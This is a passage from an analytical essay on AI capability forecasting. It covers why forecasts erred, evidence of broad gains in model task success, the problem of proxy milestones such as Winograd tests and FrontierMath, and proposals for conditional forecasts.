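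Forecasters who assumed an especially strong common cause erred in the other direction. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better models and so better coding agents. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group estimated in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%. So forecasters have erred in different directions, even if the errors go the same way across domains.

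The best evidence about less related domains comes from measured performance rather than forecasts. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of how well models did more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found that success rose gradually and broadly. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, it rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. They found little sign of success jumping in a few narrow groups of tasks while the rest stayed flat, which is the pattern we should see if developers mastered domains one at a time.

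Developers are unlikely to have paid separately for progress on each of 6,000 tasks, so the result from Mertens and colleagues is evidence against separate bursts of spending as the explanation. It is weaker evidence for a single general ability, because the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and a few widely shared skills could raise success on most of them, as in Thomson's sampling theory.

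### Proxy tasks

Some critics think forecasters are asking about the wrong things. A milestone usually stands in for a broader ability that is harder to measure. People once treated chess as a proxy for thinking, and the bar exam as a proxy for practising law, because people who can do one can generally do the other. Developers then built systems that could reach these milestones without the broader ability, so the milestones no longer indicated what had made them worth forecasting.

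The Metaculus question includes a Winograd test, whose designers wanted questions that a program couldn't answer using statistics from large collections of text. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods worked far better than anyone had expected. A forecaster in 2020 who counted a score of 90% on the test as a quarter of the way to weak general intelligence would therefore have learned less from it than planned.

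If this criticism is right, forecasters should predict success on proxies too late and success at the real activity too early. Self-driving cars fit this pattern, since people predicted them far too early while AI was beating expectations on artificial tests. The lack of an effect on employment fits less well, because most forecasters had not expected one yet.

Mathematics is a counterexample. Todd thought there might be a wide gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and producing new mathematical insight. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's claimed solution stands, the gap was narrow and FrontierMath was a good proxy. Proxies therefore have to be judged one by one, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that it is debatable which tasks count and which humans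 AI should have to match.

It is also too easy to call a milestone meaningless after AI has reached it. Forecasters can guard against this by recording in advance how much a milestone would change their other forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that did this, asking how likely AI was to soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Superforecasters gave 8% and AI forecasting experts 20%. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%, in a scenario where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

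That answer fits both explanations, because AI that does research well would also make narrow tools cheaper to build. A pair of domains without such a link would be a better test. For example, forecasters could state how much a mathematics milestone in 2027 would change their date for AI beating the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen, which is another of AI Impacts' tasks. The investment explanation predicts almost no change.
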